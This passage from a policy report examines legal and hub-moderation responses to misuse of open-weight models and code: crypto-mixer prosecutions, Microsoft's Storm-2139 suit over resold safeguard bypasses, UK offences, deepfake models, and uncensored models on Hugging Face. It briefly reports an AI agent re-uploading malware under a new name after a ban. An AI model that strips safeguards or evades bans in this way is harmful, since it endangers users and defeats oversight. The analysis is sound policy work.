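Pertsev left detention early in 2025 to prepare his appeal. At a preliminary hearing that year, his lawyers challenged the evidence that the thefts were crimes under Dutch law, complaining that prosecutors had relied mainly on news reports. They also challenged the evidence that criminals had used the project's website, which the founders could change. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) reports, based on one attendee's account, that this evidence came from 123 records collected over a single week. *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (DeFi Education Fund, 2026), by an advocacy group that supports the defence, gives no date for the appeal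 itself, but the moderator of a panel it describes hoped it would take place in 2027.

Federal prosecutors in New York charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to break sanctions on North Korea and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. His lawyers argued that the First Amendment protected him because he had only written and published code. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges in September 2024, reasoning that the case concerned what the software did. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the unlicensed business charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two, which carry up to twenty each.

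Storm's lawyers then asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors told her they wanted to retry him on the two unresolved charges. At that point she had not yet sentenced him for the conviction.

The two trials offer open-source authors only a little reassurance. Neither court accepted publication as a complete defence, but both prosecutions relied on much more than publication. The founders also maintained a website, promoted the service and profited from a related token. Two weeks after Storm's verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime, but his statement does not bind later prosecutors. In a separate case in November 2024, a federal appeals court held that the US Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable contracts because nobody owned or controlled them. The founders' lack of control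 therefore freed the code from sanctions in America but did not prevent Storm's prosecution, and in the Netherlands it counted against Pertsev.

### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft has pursued AI misuse in several countries without waiting for any government to act. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had allegedly collected customers' access keys exposed online, used them to get into Microsoft's hosted OpenAI service, and resold that access with instructions for getting past the safeguards. Users made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

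The judge let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members of the group then speculated online about who the defendants were and discussed how one of them had leaked his real name on coding sites. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame someone else. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

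Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) argues that a court in Virginia has jurisdiction because the defendants directed their acts at the state, partly by using web addresses ending in .org and .net, which are run by organisations in Reston, Virginia. It adds that the group copied images to an Amazon server in the state. If using those web addresses were enough on its own, the owners of millions of websites could face lawsuits in Virginia. As a fallback, Microsoft relied on the defendants' contacts with the United States as a whole, under a federal rule for foreign defendants over whom no single state's courts have jurisdiction.

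One defendant in Microsoft's lawsuit lived in Illinois and was the easiest to sue, because the problems of suing across borders did not apply. Microsoft dropped its claims against that person because the claims might have interfered with a criminal prosecution.

Microsoft's case did not involve published weights. Its main claims were that the defendants broke into its computers and bypassed its technical protections. The same claims would fail against someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home, because that person needs no stolen key and uses no one else's computer. The people most like open-weight contributors were those who maintained the group's proxy software, which passed users' requests through stolen accounts and whose code was on public sites. Even they would have faced little liability if the keys had been their own.

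Suits like this are better at shutting things down than at recovering money. In April 2026 Spotify and several record companies won a $322 million judgment against the operators of Anna's Archive, an online library of pirated works, who never appeared in court. Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs are unlikely to be paid. The judgment also ordered hosting companies and internet providers to shut the sites down.

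Defendants who appear in court can still lose. SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators* describes two named men whom Google accused of running a network of infected computers. They persuaded the judge to cancel a default ruling by arguing that Google had not served them and that the court had no jurisdiction over them. She later entered judgment against them because they failed to cooperate in handing over evidence.

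### Making it a crime to make a model

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which plainly covers a model adapter. The maximum sentence is five years.

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but prosecutors cannot use this offence until the government brings it into force. In late August, the official text still marked it as prospective. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the offence will apply throughout the United Kingdom, and ministers can authorise organisations to hold such models for testing.

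A UK national who makes such a model abroad commits the offence even if the act is legal there. A UK resident who is not a national commits it abroad only if the act is also a crime there, a condition known as dual criminality. Neither rule covers a Brazilian who uploads the model from São Paulo. Prosecutors might argue that supplying the file to someone in Manchester is partly a crime in England, but they would still need the Brazilian to come to Britain.

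A companion offence in the same Act covers generators of fake intimate images, the "nudify" tools that undress people in photographs. It has been in force since 29 June 2026, and carries up to three years. The two offences differ in ways that matter to contributors:

| | Child abuse image generators | Fake intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Possession alone | An offence | Not an offence |
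| What decides the purpose | Whether someone made or adapted it for that use | Whether a reasonable person would think so, given all the circumstances |
| Main defence | For possession or supply: the accused did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |

Both offences are easiest to prove when a model was built to produce illegal images. If someone trains an adapter on pictures of abuse, the training data proves its purpose, and possessing the pictures is already a serious crime. The offences are harder to prove for a general image model, even one whose maker has removed the filters, because it may be able to produce illegal images without anyone having made it for that. The reasonable-person test gives prosecutors more latitude, because a court could consider the model's name, the sample pictures on its page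 and the forum where its maker advertised it. A hobbyist who posts an unfiltered portrait model with landscapes and fantasy characters as examples would be much harder to convict than one who posts the same file under the title "undress anyone".

The defence of reasonable steps is hard to apply to published weights. A company running a nudify website can check for consent, block certain requests and close accounts. A contributor can choose the training data carefully and forbid abuse in the licence, but can take no further steps after someone downloads the file. A court could reasonably conclude that careful choices before release were enough. It could also follow the Dutch reasoning and say that the contributor chose a form of release that left no way to stop misuse.

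Merge authors and dataset contributors could be liable even if they trained nothing. Adding an illegal adapter to a merge arguably adapts the merge for the same use. A collection of captioned pictures made to train such a model might count as a thing for "facilitating the creation" of abuse images, although the Act is recent and no court has had to decide how far that phrase goes. Hubs have more protection than contributors, because a site that stores the file for a user commits neither offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

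In June 2025 the European Parliament similarly voted to make it a crime to possess or distribute AI systems designed for child sexual abuse, as part of its position on a new EU directive. In the United States, the Constitution may be an obstacle to such a law. Federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man in 2024 with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of children who did not exist. In 2025 a judge threw out the possession charge, because Americans may generally keep obscene material at home, but let the charges over making and sending the pictures stand. If private possession of the pictures is protected, an offence of privately possessing the model would probably meet the same objection.

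In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced Operation Cumberland, a Danish-led investigation of AI-generated abuse material involving police in 19 countries. They identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. The main suspect was a Dane who allegedly made the images and ran the website where people paid to see them. Although the police were pursuing people for images they made or watched, Europol called the investigation exceptionally challenging, especially because of a lack of national laws on such material.

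### The American proposal on rogue agents

Around the end of September 2026, US senators from both parties pushed for broader criminal liability, along with civil liability, for the makers and users of advanced AI models that people or agents misuse. They argued that this would give companies more reason to fight cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The Hawley and Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents is part of the same effort to change the law after the break-in at Hugging Face.

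The senators had large companies in mind, but the word "maker" could fit a fine-tuner who trains an open-weight model to find security holes. The law's reach would depend largely on the state of mind that Congress required. Punishing only people who knew the model would break into computers would add little to existing hacking law, which already covers those who knowingly help. If the law also punished carelessness, it could catch a contributor who had never thought about hacking, such as one who accidentally weakened a model's refusals while improving its coding ability.

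A careless-maker offence would also be hard to enforce abroad. Few countries are likely to have one, so requests to extradite foreign fine-tuners would often fail on dual criminality, much as the case against de Guzman did. The penalty would then fall mainly on American fine-tuners, even though the most popular base models are Chinese and contributors live around the world.

### How often, and for what

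Courts have punished few software developers for what strangers did with their tools, and most of those punished also ran a service. William Hill and Keonne Rodriguez, two Americans, built Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin app with a mixing service that ran through the company's own server. Portuguese police arrested Hill at the request of the United States in 2024, and he appeared in a New York court that summer. Both men pleaded guilty to conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Hill was sentenced to four years in prison and Rodriguez to five.

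Roman Sterlingov, a Russian and Swedish citizen, operated an older mixer called Bitcoin Fog. American agents arrested him when he landed in Los Angeles in 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. He contested the forensic evidence linking him to the service and the decision to try him in Washington, D.C. An appeals court rejected both arguments in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

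All of these defendants lived in, travelled to or stayed in a country where the authorities were willing to arrest them, and money passed through systems they had built and kept running. Ordinary fine-tuners have no server to shut down and usually earn nothing from the model. None of the cases depended on publishing a fine-tune, a merge or an adapter.

Pertsev badly damaged his defence by ignoring complaints while he continued to improve the tool. A contributor who does the same takes a real risk in the Netherlands, at least until Pertsev's appeal is decided. People who build a model for an illegal purpose face the clearest risk, particularly if they are British or might visit Britain. The Brazilian fine-tuner's careless medical model fits neither description and is very unlikely to reach a criminal court.

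## What model hubs have done about individual uploaders

The Brazilian fine-tuner is very unlikely to face a criminal court, but Hugging Face could take the medical model offline in an afternoon. Unlike courts and regulators, hubs deal with contributors every day, so their record is the best evidence of what happens when someone tries to sanction an individual. They usually remove the file and take no action against the uploader.

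### From a report to a removal

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, traced how Hugging Face, GitHub (a general site for sharing code) and Civitai came to police what their users post. Hugging Face launched its hub without any public terms of service. The first version, from May 2021, let the company remove anything at its sole discretion if it had "a concern". The procedure has grown since then, and it now runs roughly like this:

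1. **Report.** A user flags a model on the site or by email, or a rights holder or government sends a formal request.
2. **Review.** Staff compare the model with the content policy. Since 2023 they have also considered where it came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Some of the discussion takes place in public, on a forum attached to the model's page.
3. **Friction.** Staff can ask for a warning on the page, switch off the online demo, or make the model harder to find. Uploaders can also gate a model themselves, so that people must accept conditions and share their contact details before downloading it.
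4. **Removal.** Staff disable the files.
5. **Account sanction.** The company suspends or closes the account.

Apart from gating, the company's own employees make all these decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act gives uploaders some protection by requiring hosts to explain removals and larger platforms to hear appeals. Those platforms must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million are exempt from the appeal and suspension rules. American copyright law similarly requires a host to have a policy of terminating repeat infringers if it wants protection from damages.

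These two rules are the main legal pressure on hubs to take the fifth step. They cover illegal or infringing material, and neither requires a hub to close the account of someone whose models are dangerous but lawful.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Gorwa and Veale give two reasons why a moderator can't look at a model and decide whether it breaks the rules, as they could with a picture. First, a model can contain material it was trained on. Researchers showed that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. Second, a model can combine facts from several places into something that none of them contained, such as a profile that links a person's work biography to an old dating page. A moderator who had read all the training data might still miss that.

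The second reason is that a model is a tool, and most tools have more than one use. Gorwa and Veale describe three ways to judge one:

- **Intended use**, which moderators can usually infer from the model's title and description.
- **Realised misuse**, which means acting once the hub learns that people have misused the model, whatever its maker wanted.
- **Potential use**, which means asking what the model could do and how bad that would be.

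They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Judging intended use takes by far the least work, but it relies on a title and description that the uploader writes. The other two require evidence from outside the hub or expert testing, and a small moderation team has little of either.

Hugging Face probably wouldn't catch the Brazilian model in the painkiller case. Nothing on the model's page would suggest a harmful purpose, and the company would learn of the wrong dose only if someone traced it to the model and reported it. The policy that Gorwa and Veale reproduce did ban content that "harms others", which is broad enough to cover almost anything staff learn about. The Polish dataset would have been easier to remove, because the policy also banned content that violates a third party's privacy, and posts about people's medicines may well do that.

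### GPT-4chan and the first content policy

Hugging Face had to write proper rules because of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from a notoriously racist section of 4chan. In 2022 he let a bot running the model post there more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could try it in a browser.

Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's page that he did not support the experiment. He was still willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and the company disabled the demo and one-click deployment. Staff then decided to block all access to the model, but Kilcher kept his account. Gorwa and Veale note that the company had no content policy that covered the case. The bot, which had done the most obvious harm, ran outside the hub, so the company had no control over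 it.

The company published a content policy that August. It set clear rules for comments but only invited discussion about models and datasets. In June 2023 it applied a single list of restricted content to everything.

The list also covers anything that breaks an applicable licence. Hugging Face used that ground in 2023 to remove a voice model that apparently let people generate singing in the voice of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Staff cited a ban on political activities in the licence of a project on which the model was built. The company published a takedown request with parts blacked out, so it is unclear whether the complaint came from the licence's author, a government or someone else. In 2021 GitHub had received requests to remove similar models on the ground that they broke Chinese law, and it apparently left many of them online outside China.

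Satire of a head of state is lawful in most democracies, so the case shows the risk of letting licence authors set a hub's rules. But such rules could also be useful against careless contributors. If the Chinese company in the painkiller case had forbidden medical use, Hugging Face could have removed the Brazilian model for breaching the licence, without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

### Civitai and models of real people

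Civitai began with almost no moderation. When an artist complained about a model that imitated his style, the company emailed him that it would leave the model up and hold a contest for the best imitation. It published fuller rules in 2023, including a ban on showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context". But human moderators checked new images before they appeared only if the model's uploader had labelled the model as depicting a real person or a child, which gave people who wanted to make abusive images a reason not to use the label. Gorwa and Veale also found the company reluctant to remove offending users as well as their models.

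*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the public descriptions of thousands of models on Civitai and Hugging Face. It identified almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people, mostly on Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. Women were the targets of 96 per cent of the models, and the subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Because the count relies on what uploaders wrote, it would miss any model with a vague name. A download doesn't prove that someone made a sexual image, although many of the descriptions signalled that purpose.

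Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, it did so because payment processors did not want to be associated with such material. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 of these models. The company gave the uploaders short notice first.

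During that period, volunteers organised on Discord to save the models, downloading them in bulk and uploading them to Hugging Face under names that did not reveal what they were. 404 Media found more than 5,000 there by checking the Zurich researchers' list against an index the volunteers had built. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions.

The ban seems to have achieved more than the headline implies. If Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and about 5,000 turned up on Hugging Face, roughly nine in ten had not moved there when 404 Media looked. The volunteers were still working, and some models may have gone to other sites or private groups. But the copies that did move had lost their names and sample pictures and no longer appeared in search results, so a casual visitor to Hugging Face would not have come across them.

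The index also weakens any claim that Hugging Face could not have found the copies. Civitai identified every model by its hash, and the volunteers used the same hashes to help people find the files. If the two hubs had shared a list of hashes, Hugging Face could have blocked each exact copy at upload. Uploaders would have learned to avoid a match by altering the files slightly, but this would have meant more work for volunteers moving thousands of models in bulk.

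A week after the story, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quoted Hugging Face's head of communications, who said the company's team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and invited people to report it. She did not say whether the company was itself looking for the models. 404 Media pointed out that the content policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people. The policy banned sexual content made without consent, but a model of an actor's face produces such content only when a user prompts it to.

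Civitai and Hugging Face both acted against files rather than the people who uploaded them. The original uploaders lost their models, but those who openly defied one hub's ban by re-uploading the models to another seem to have faced no consequences.

### Demos on the hub's own servers

Hugging Face also lets people publish Spaces, small apps that let visitors use a model in the browser. The company has much more control over Spaces than over downloaded weights, because the apps run on its own computers and stop when it switches them off.

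For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics investigated the most popular Spaces and set up some of its own to see what visitors would ask for. It found that 73 per cent of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83 per cent of those tried to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. It counted 6.7 per cent as targeting a minor. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited showed any evidence of moderation. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, reports that seven of the nine leading image-editing Spaces complied when the researchers tried them.

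Nine apps is a small sample, and visitors to an unfamiliar image editor may not resemble the hub's ordinary users. These limits do less to explain the lack of moderation, since a Space's owner could have added a filter and Hugging Face could have required one.

The response was aimed at the company and barely mentioned the people who built the Spaces. On 30 July the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face from Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked what review the company had applied before such a tool became public. France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal online content, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. Those who favour placing duties on companies would expect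 this focus, because a senator can write to Hugging Face and get a reply, while the app's owner may be known only by a username.

Since May 2026 the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't clearly cover models that could produce such images.

### What happened after three datasets came down

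Dataset contributors have had more trouble than model makers, usually because of copyright. Books3 is the best-known case. In 2020 Shawn Presser, an independent American developer, published the text of about 196,000 books taken from a pirate site, so that others could train language models on material like that used by the big laboratories. The Eye, an archive site, hosted the file and removed it in August 2023 after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Hugging Face later marked its own Books3 page as defunct because of reported copyright infringement.

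Copies kept circulating through file-sharing networks, and the models that companies had already trained on the books stayed in use. Authors then sued companies, including Meta, which had used Books3 to train its Llama models. Presser had published under a real name, lived in the United States and spoke openly to journalists. A claimant could easily have identified him and shown what was in the file, but there is no known lawsuit against him, presumably because the authors preferred defendants who could pay.

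LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, was an index of 5.85 billion links to captioned online images. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that it included more than 3,200 links to suspected child sexual abuse images, over 1,000 of which outside experts had confirmed. LAION itself withdrew the dataset, worked with child protection organisations to remove 2,236 suspect links, and published the new version in August 2024.

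This is the most responsible outcome of the three, and it depended on an organisation with a name, a reputation and staff willing to spend months on the repair. The organisation could not, though, change the copies that others had downloaded or the models they had trained. In the same month, the company Runway deleted a popular version of Stable Diffusion, trained on LAION data, from its Hugging Face page, but other users soon uploaded it again.

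The third dataset came from a pseudonymous individual who, in spring 2025, uploaded to Hugging Face about 12.6 million stories and other works taken from Archive of Our Own, a volunteer-run fan fiction site. The non-profit behind the site sent a copyright notice, and Hugging Face disabled the dataset. Fans who followed the case reported that the uploader contested the removal and posted copies on other sites.

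An uploader who contests a removal under American copyright law must send the host a counter-notice with their name, address and telephone number, and must accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host then restores the material within about two weeks unless the complainant sues. Gorwa and Veale observe that anonymous developers may be unwilling to file a counter-notice because it exposes them to lawsuits. Filing one is among the few ordinary procedures on a hub that require a legal name, but an uploader who would rather not give their name can use a different site.

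All three removals took down the original copy, but none led to any known penalty for the person or group that published it.

### Models with their safeguards removed

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a report in the newsletter Transformer. AI Forensics (2026) counted over 2.9 million models on the site that month, so the tagged models made up about 0.2 per cent of the total. Their popularity and the capabilities of their base models make them more important than that share suggests. Stokel-Walker cites tests in which Anthropic found that one recent Chinese open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions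 were removed.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified version of that model, which its uploader had explicitly advertised for offensive cyberattacks. The uploader's other models stayed online. In November, these included another modified copy of the same base model, which users could download after accepting some conditions, and at least one model that the uploader had updated within the previous few days. Similarly advertised models from other people also stayed online. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the rest.

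The content policy suggests a likely reason. It prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. The October model was easy to remove under this rule because its label named an attack as its purpose. Describing the same weights as "unrestricted" would have left their intended use unclear, so an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a less explicit name, much as the Civitai volunteers did.

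People who work on these models disagree about whether the hub should be stricter. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine", which people can use for good or bad purposes. Security researchers have legitimate reasons to want a model that will discuss attacks. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but thought offering such a model to everybody was a different matter. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, said he felt "a bit torn".

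Woodward's distinction seems right, and it applies to the uploader as well as the hub. Someone who removes a model's safeguards at home gives one person a tool, but publishing the model on the largest hub, with a description and ready-made files, gives it to people who could not have made it. Banning every such model would also affect researchers and people who merely dislike being lectured, so a hub that wanted a middle course could gate these models and verify who downloads them.

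A new owner may eventually make that choice. Nvidia agreed on 3 September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and Huang (2026), its chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would stay open to models from every developer. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department is asking whether the sale would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, and that Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Nvidia could afford far more moderators than Hugging Face can, and would be a more attractive defendant if they did their job badly. It is unclear whether Nvidia would use them against individual accounts.

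### Would identity checks help?

Banning an uploader means little if they can return with a new email address. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a malicious uploader on 24 November who posted a second harmful model under a new name five hours after the first. An AI agent made the uploads, which makes returning even easier. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day. If the site had checked identity documents first, the person behind the agent would also have needed a second identity to post under the new name.

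Identity checks would also make other remedies work better. A court order to the hub would produce a verified name instead of an untraceable email address. Contributors who knew this would probably read complaints more carefully. A hub could safely give a first offender a short suspension, because they could not avoid it by opening another account.

Hugging Face's requirements fall on the wrong people. When an uploader gates a model, downloaders have to hand over contact details, but nobody asks the uploader for anything comparable. Gorwa and Veale note that hubs don't verify the downloaders' details, and suggest that the result may be closer to "friction theatre" than to real prevention.

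China already has a real-name system. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires services that let people publish information to collect users' real identities, and 2023 rules on AI-generated media require providers to verify users, for example through a mobile number or identity card. Users can still show a nickname in public. These rules cover Chinese hubs such as Alibaba's ModelScope, so the Chinese authorities should be able to identify the people behind most uploads there. The effect on the number of harmful models is hard to tell because Chinese sites also censor heavily, and a person who uploads fewer risky models there may be responding to the censorship, the name check or both.

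South Korea offers better evidence, although its law covered comments and videos, not models. From 2007 it required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. Google responded in 2009 by switching off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube, but users could get round this by changing their country setting. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million people from a Korean internet company. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012, partly because illegal posts had not fallen significantly and users had moved to foreign sites.

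Model uploaders could move just as easily. Some didn't need to, because other versions of an app that undressed photographs of women were still on GitHub four years after the site took down copies in 2019. In November 2026 one of five malicious models that Hugging Face had disabled was still available from another host, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). At least one model-sharing service that Gorwa and Veale listed in 2023 ran directly between users' computers and had no content policy. People who expect trouble already take steps to hide. Gorwa and Veale describe people who worked on a face-swapping program on GitHub under anonymous second accounts, although programmers there normally want credit for popular work.

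Having to move to another site is still a setback for some users and contributors. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examined forums where people trade resources for making fake intimate pictures. Technically skilled users gathered in some communities, such as 4chan, and less skilled users in others, such as Reddit. A skilled maker will find the new site within a day. Many less skilled users depend on a large hub with search, sample pictures and a download button, and some of them will give up. Contributors who want an audience also lose by moving, because they can impress or harm fewer users on an obscure site.

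Checking every uploader's identity would do a lot of harm for that gain. A hobbyist who makes pictures of hanbok would have to give identity documents to a company that could lose them, as the Korean one did, and some people, including critics of their own governments, have good reasons to publish under a pseudonym. A few models attract a large share of the downloads, so a hub could reduce this harm by asking for identification only when a model passes some number of downloads, when its safeguards have been removed, or when its uploader has already had a file taken down. The merge author in the painkiller case would meet the second condition if the hub could detect the change, but it often could not, because many merges don't declare their parent models.

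Unless the other large hubs adopted it too, such a rule would mostly move popular uploads from one hub to another. Payment processors got Civitai to change its policy because the site needed them. They have much less influence over a hub that hosts files without taking money from uploaders.

### What a hub can do to a person

A hub can close an account and remove everything in it at once. This is a serious loss for a contributor who works under a real name, because they also lose their followers, download counts and the links from other people's models, which are much of what an unpaid hobbyist gets for the work. The two freelancers whom Kang and colleagues interviewed might also lose clients. The merge author, who has only a username, would just have to choose a new one.

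Hugging Face came closest to acting against a person in the November malware case, when it disabled everything one uploader had posted. It had strong grounds, because the files were built to steal passwords and keys from anyone who opened them, and no honest user had a reason to keep them. With models that are only risky, it has acted on one file at a time. The uploader whose model was removed in October could publish another from the same account.

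The public record probably understates what hubs do about individual uploaders. Hugging Face publishes takedown requests, but these concern files, and outsiders seldom learn that an account has been suspended unless its owner complains. The most severe thing a hub can do to an individual is report them to the police, and it then depends on others to identify and prosecute the person. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse images they discover to a national clearing house, which passes the details to investigators.
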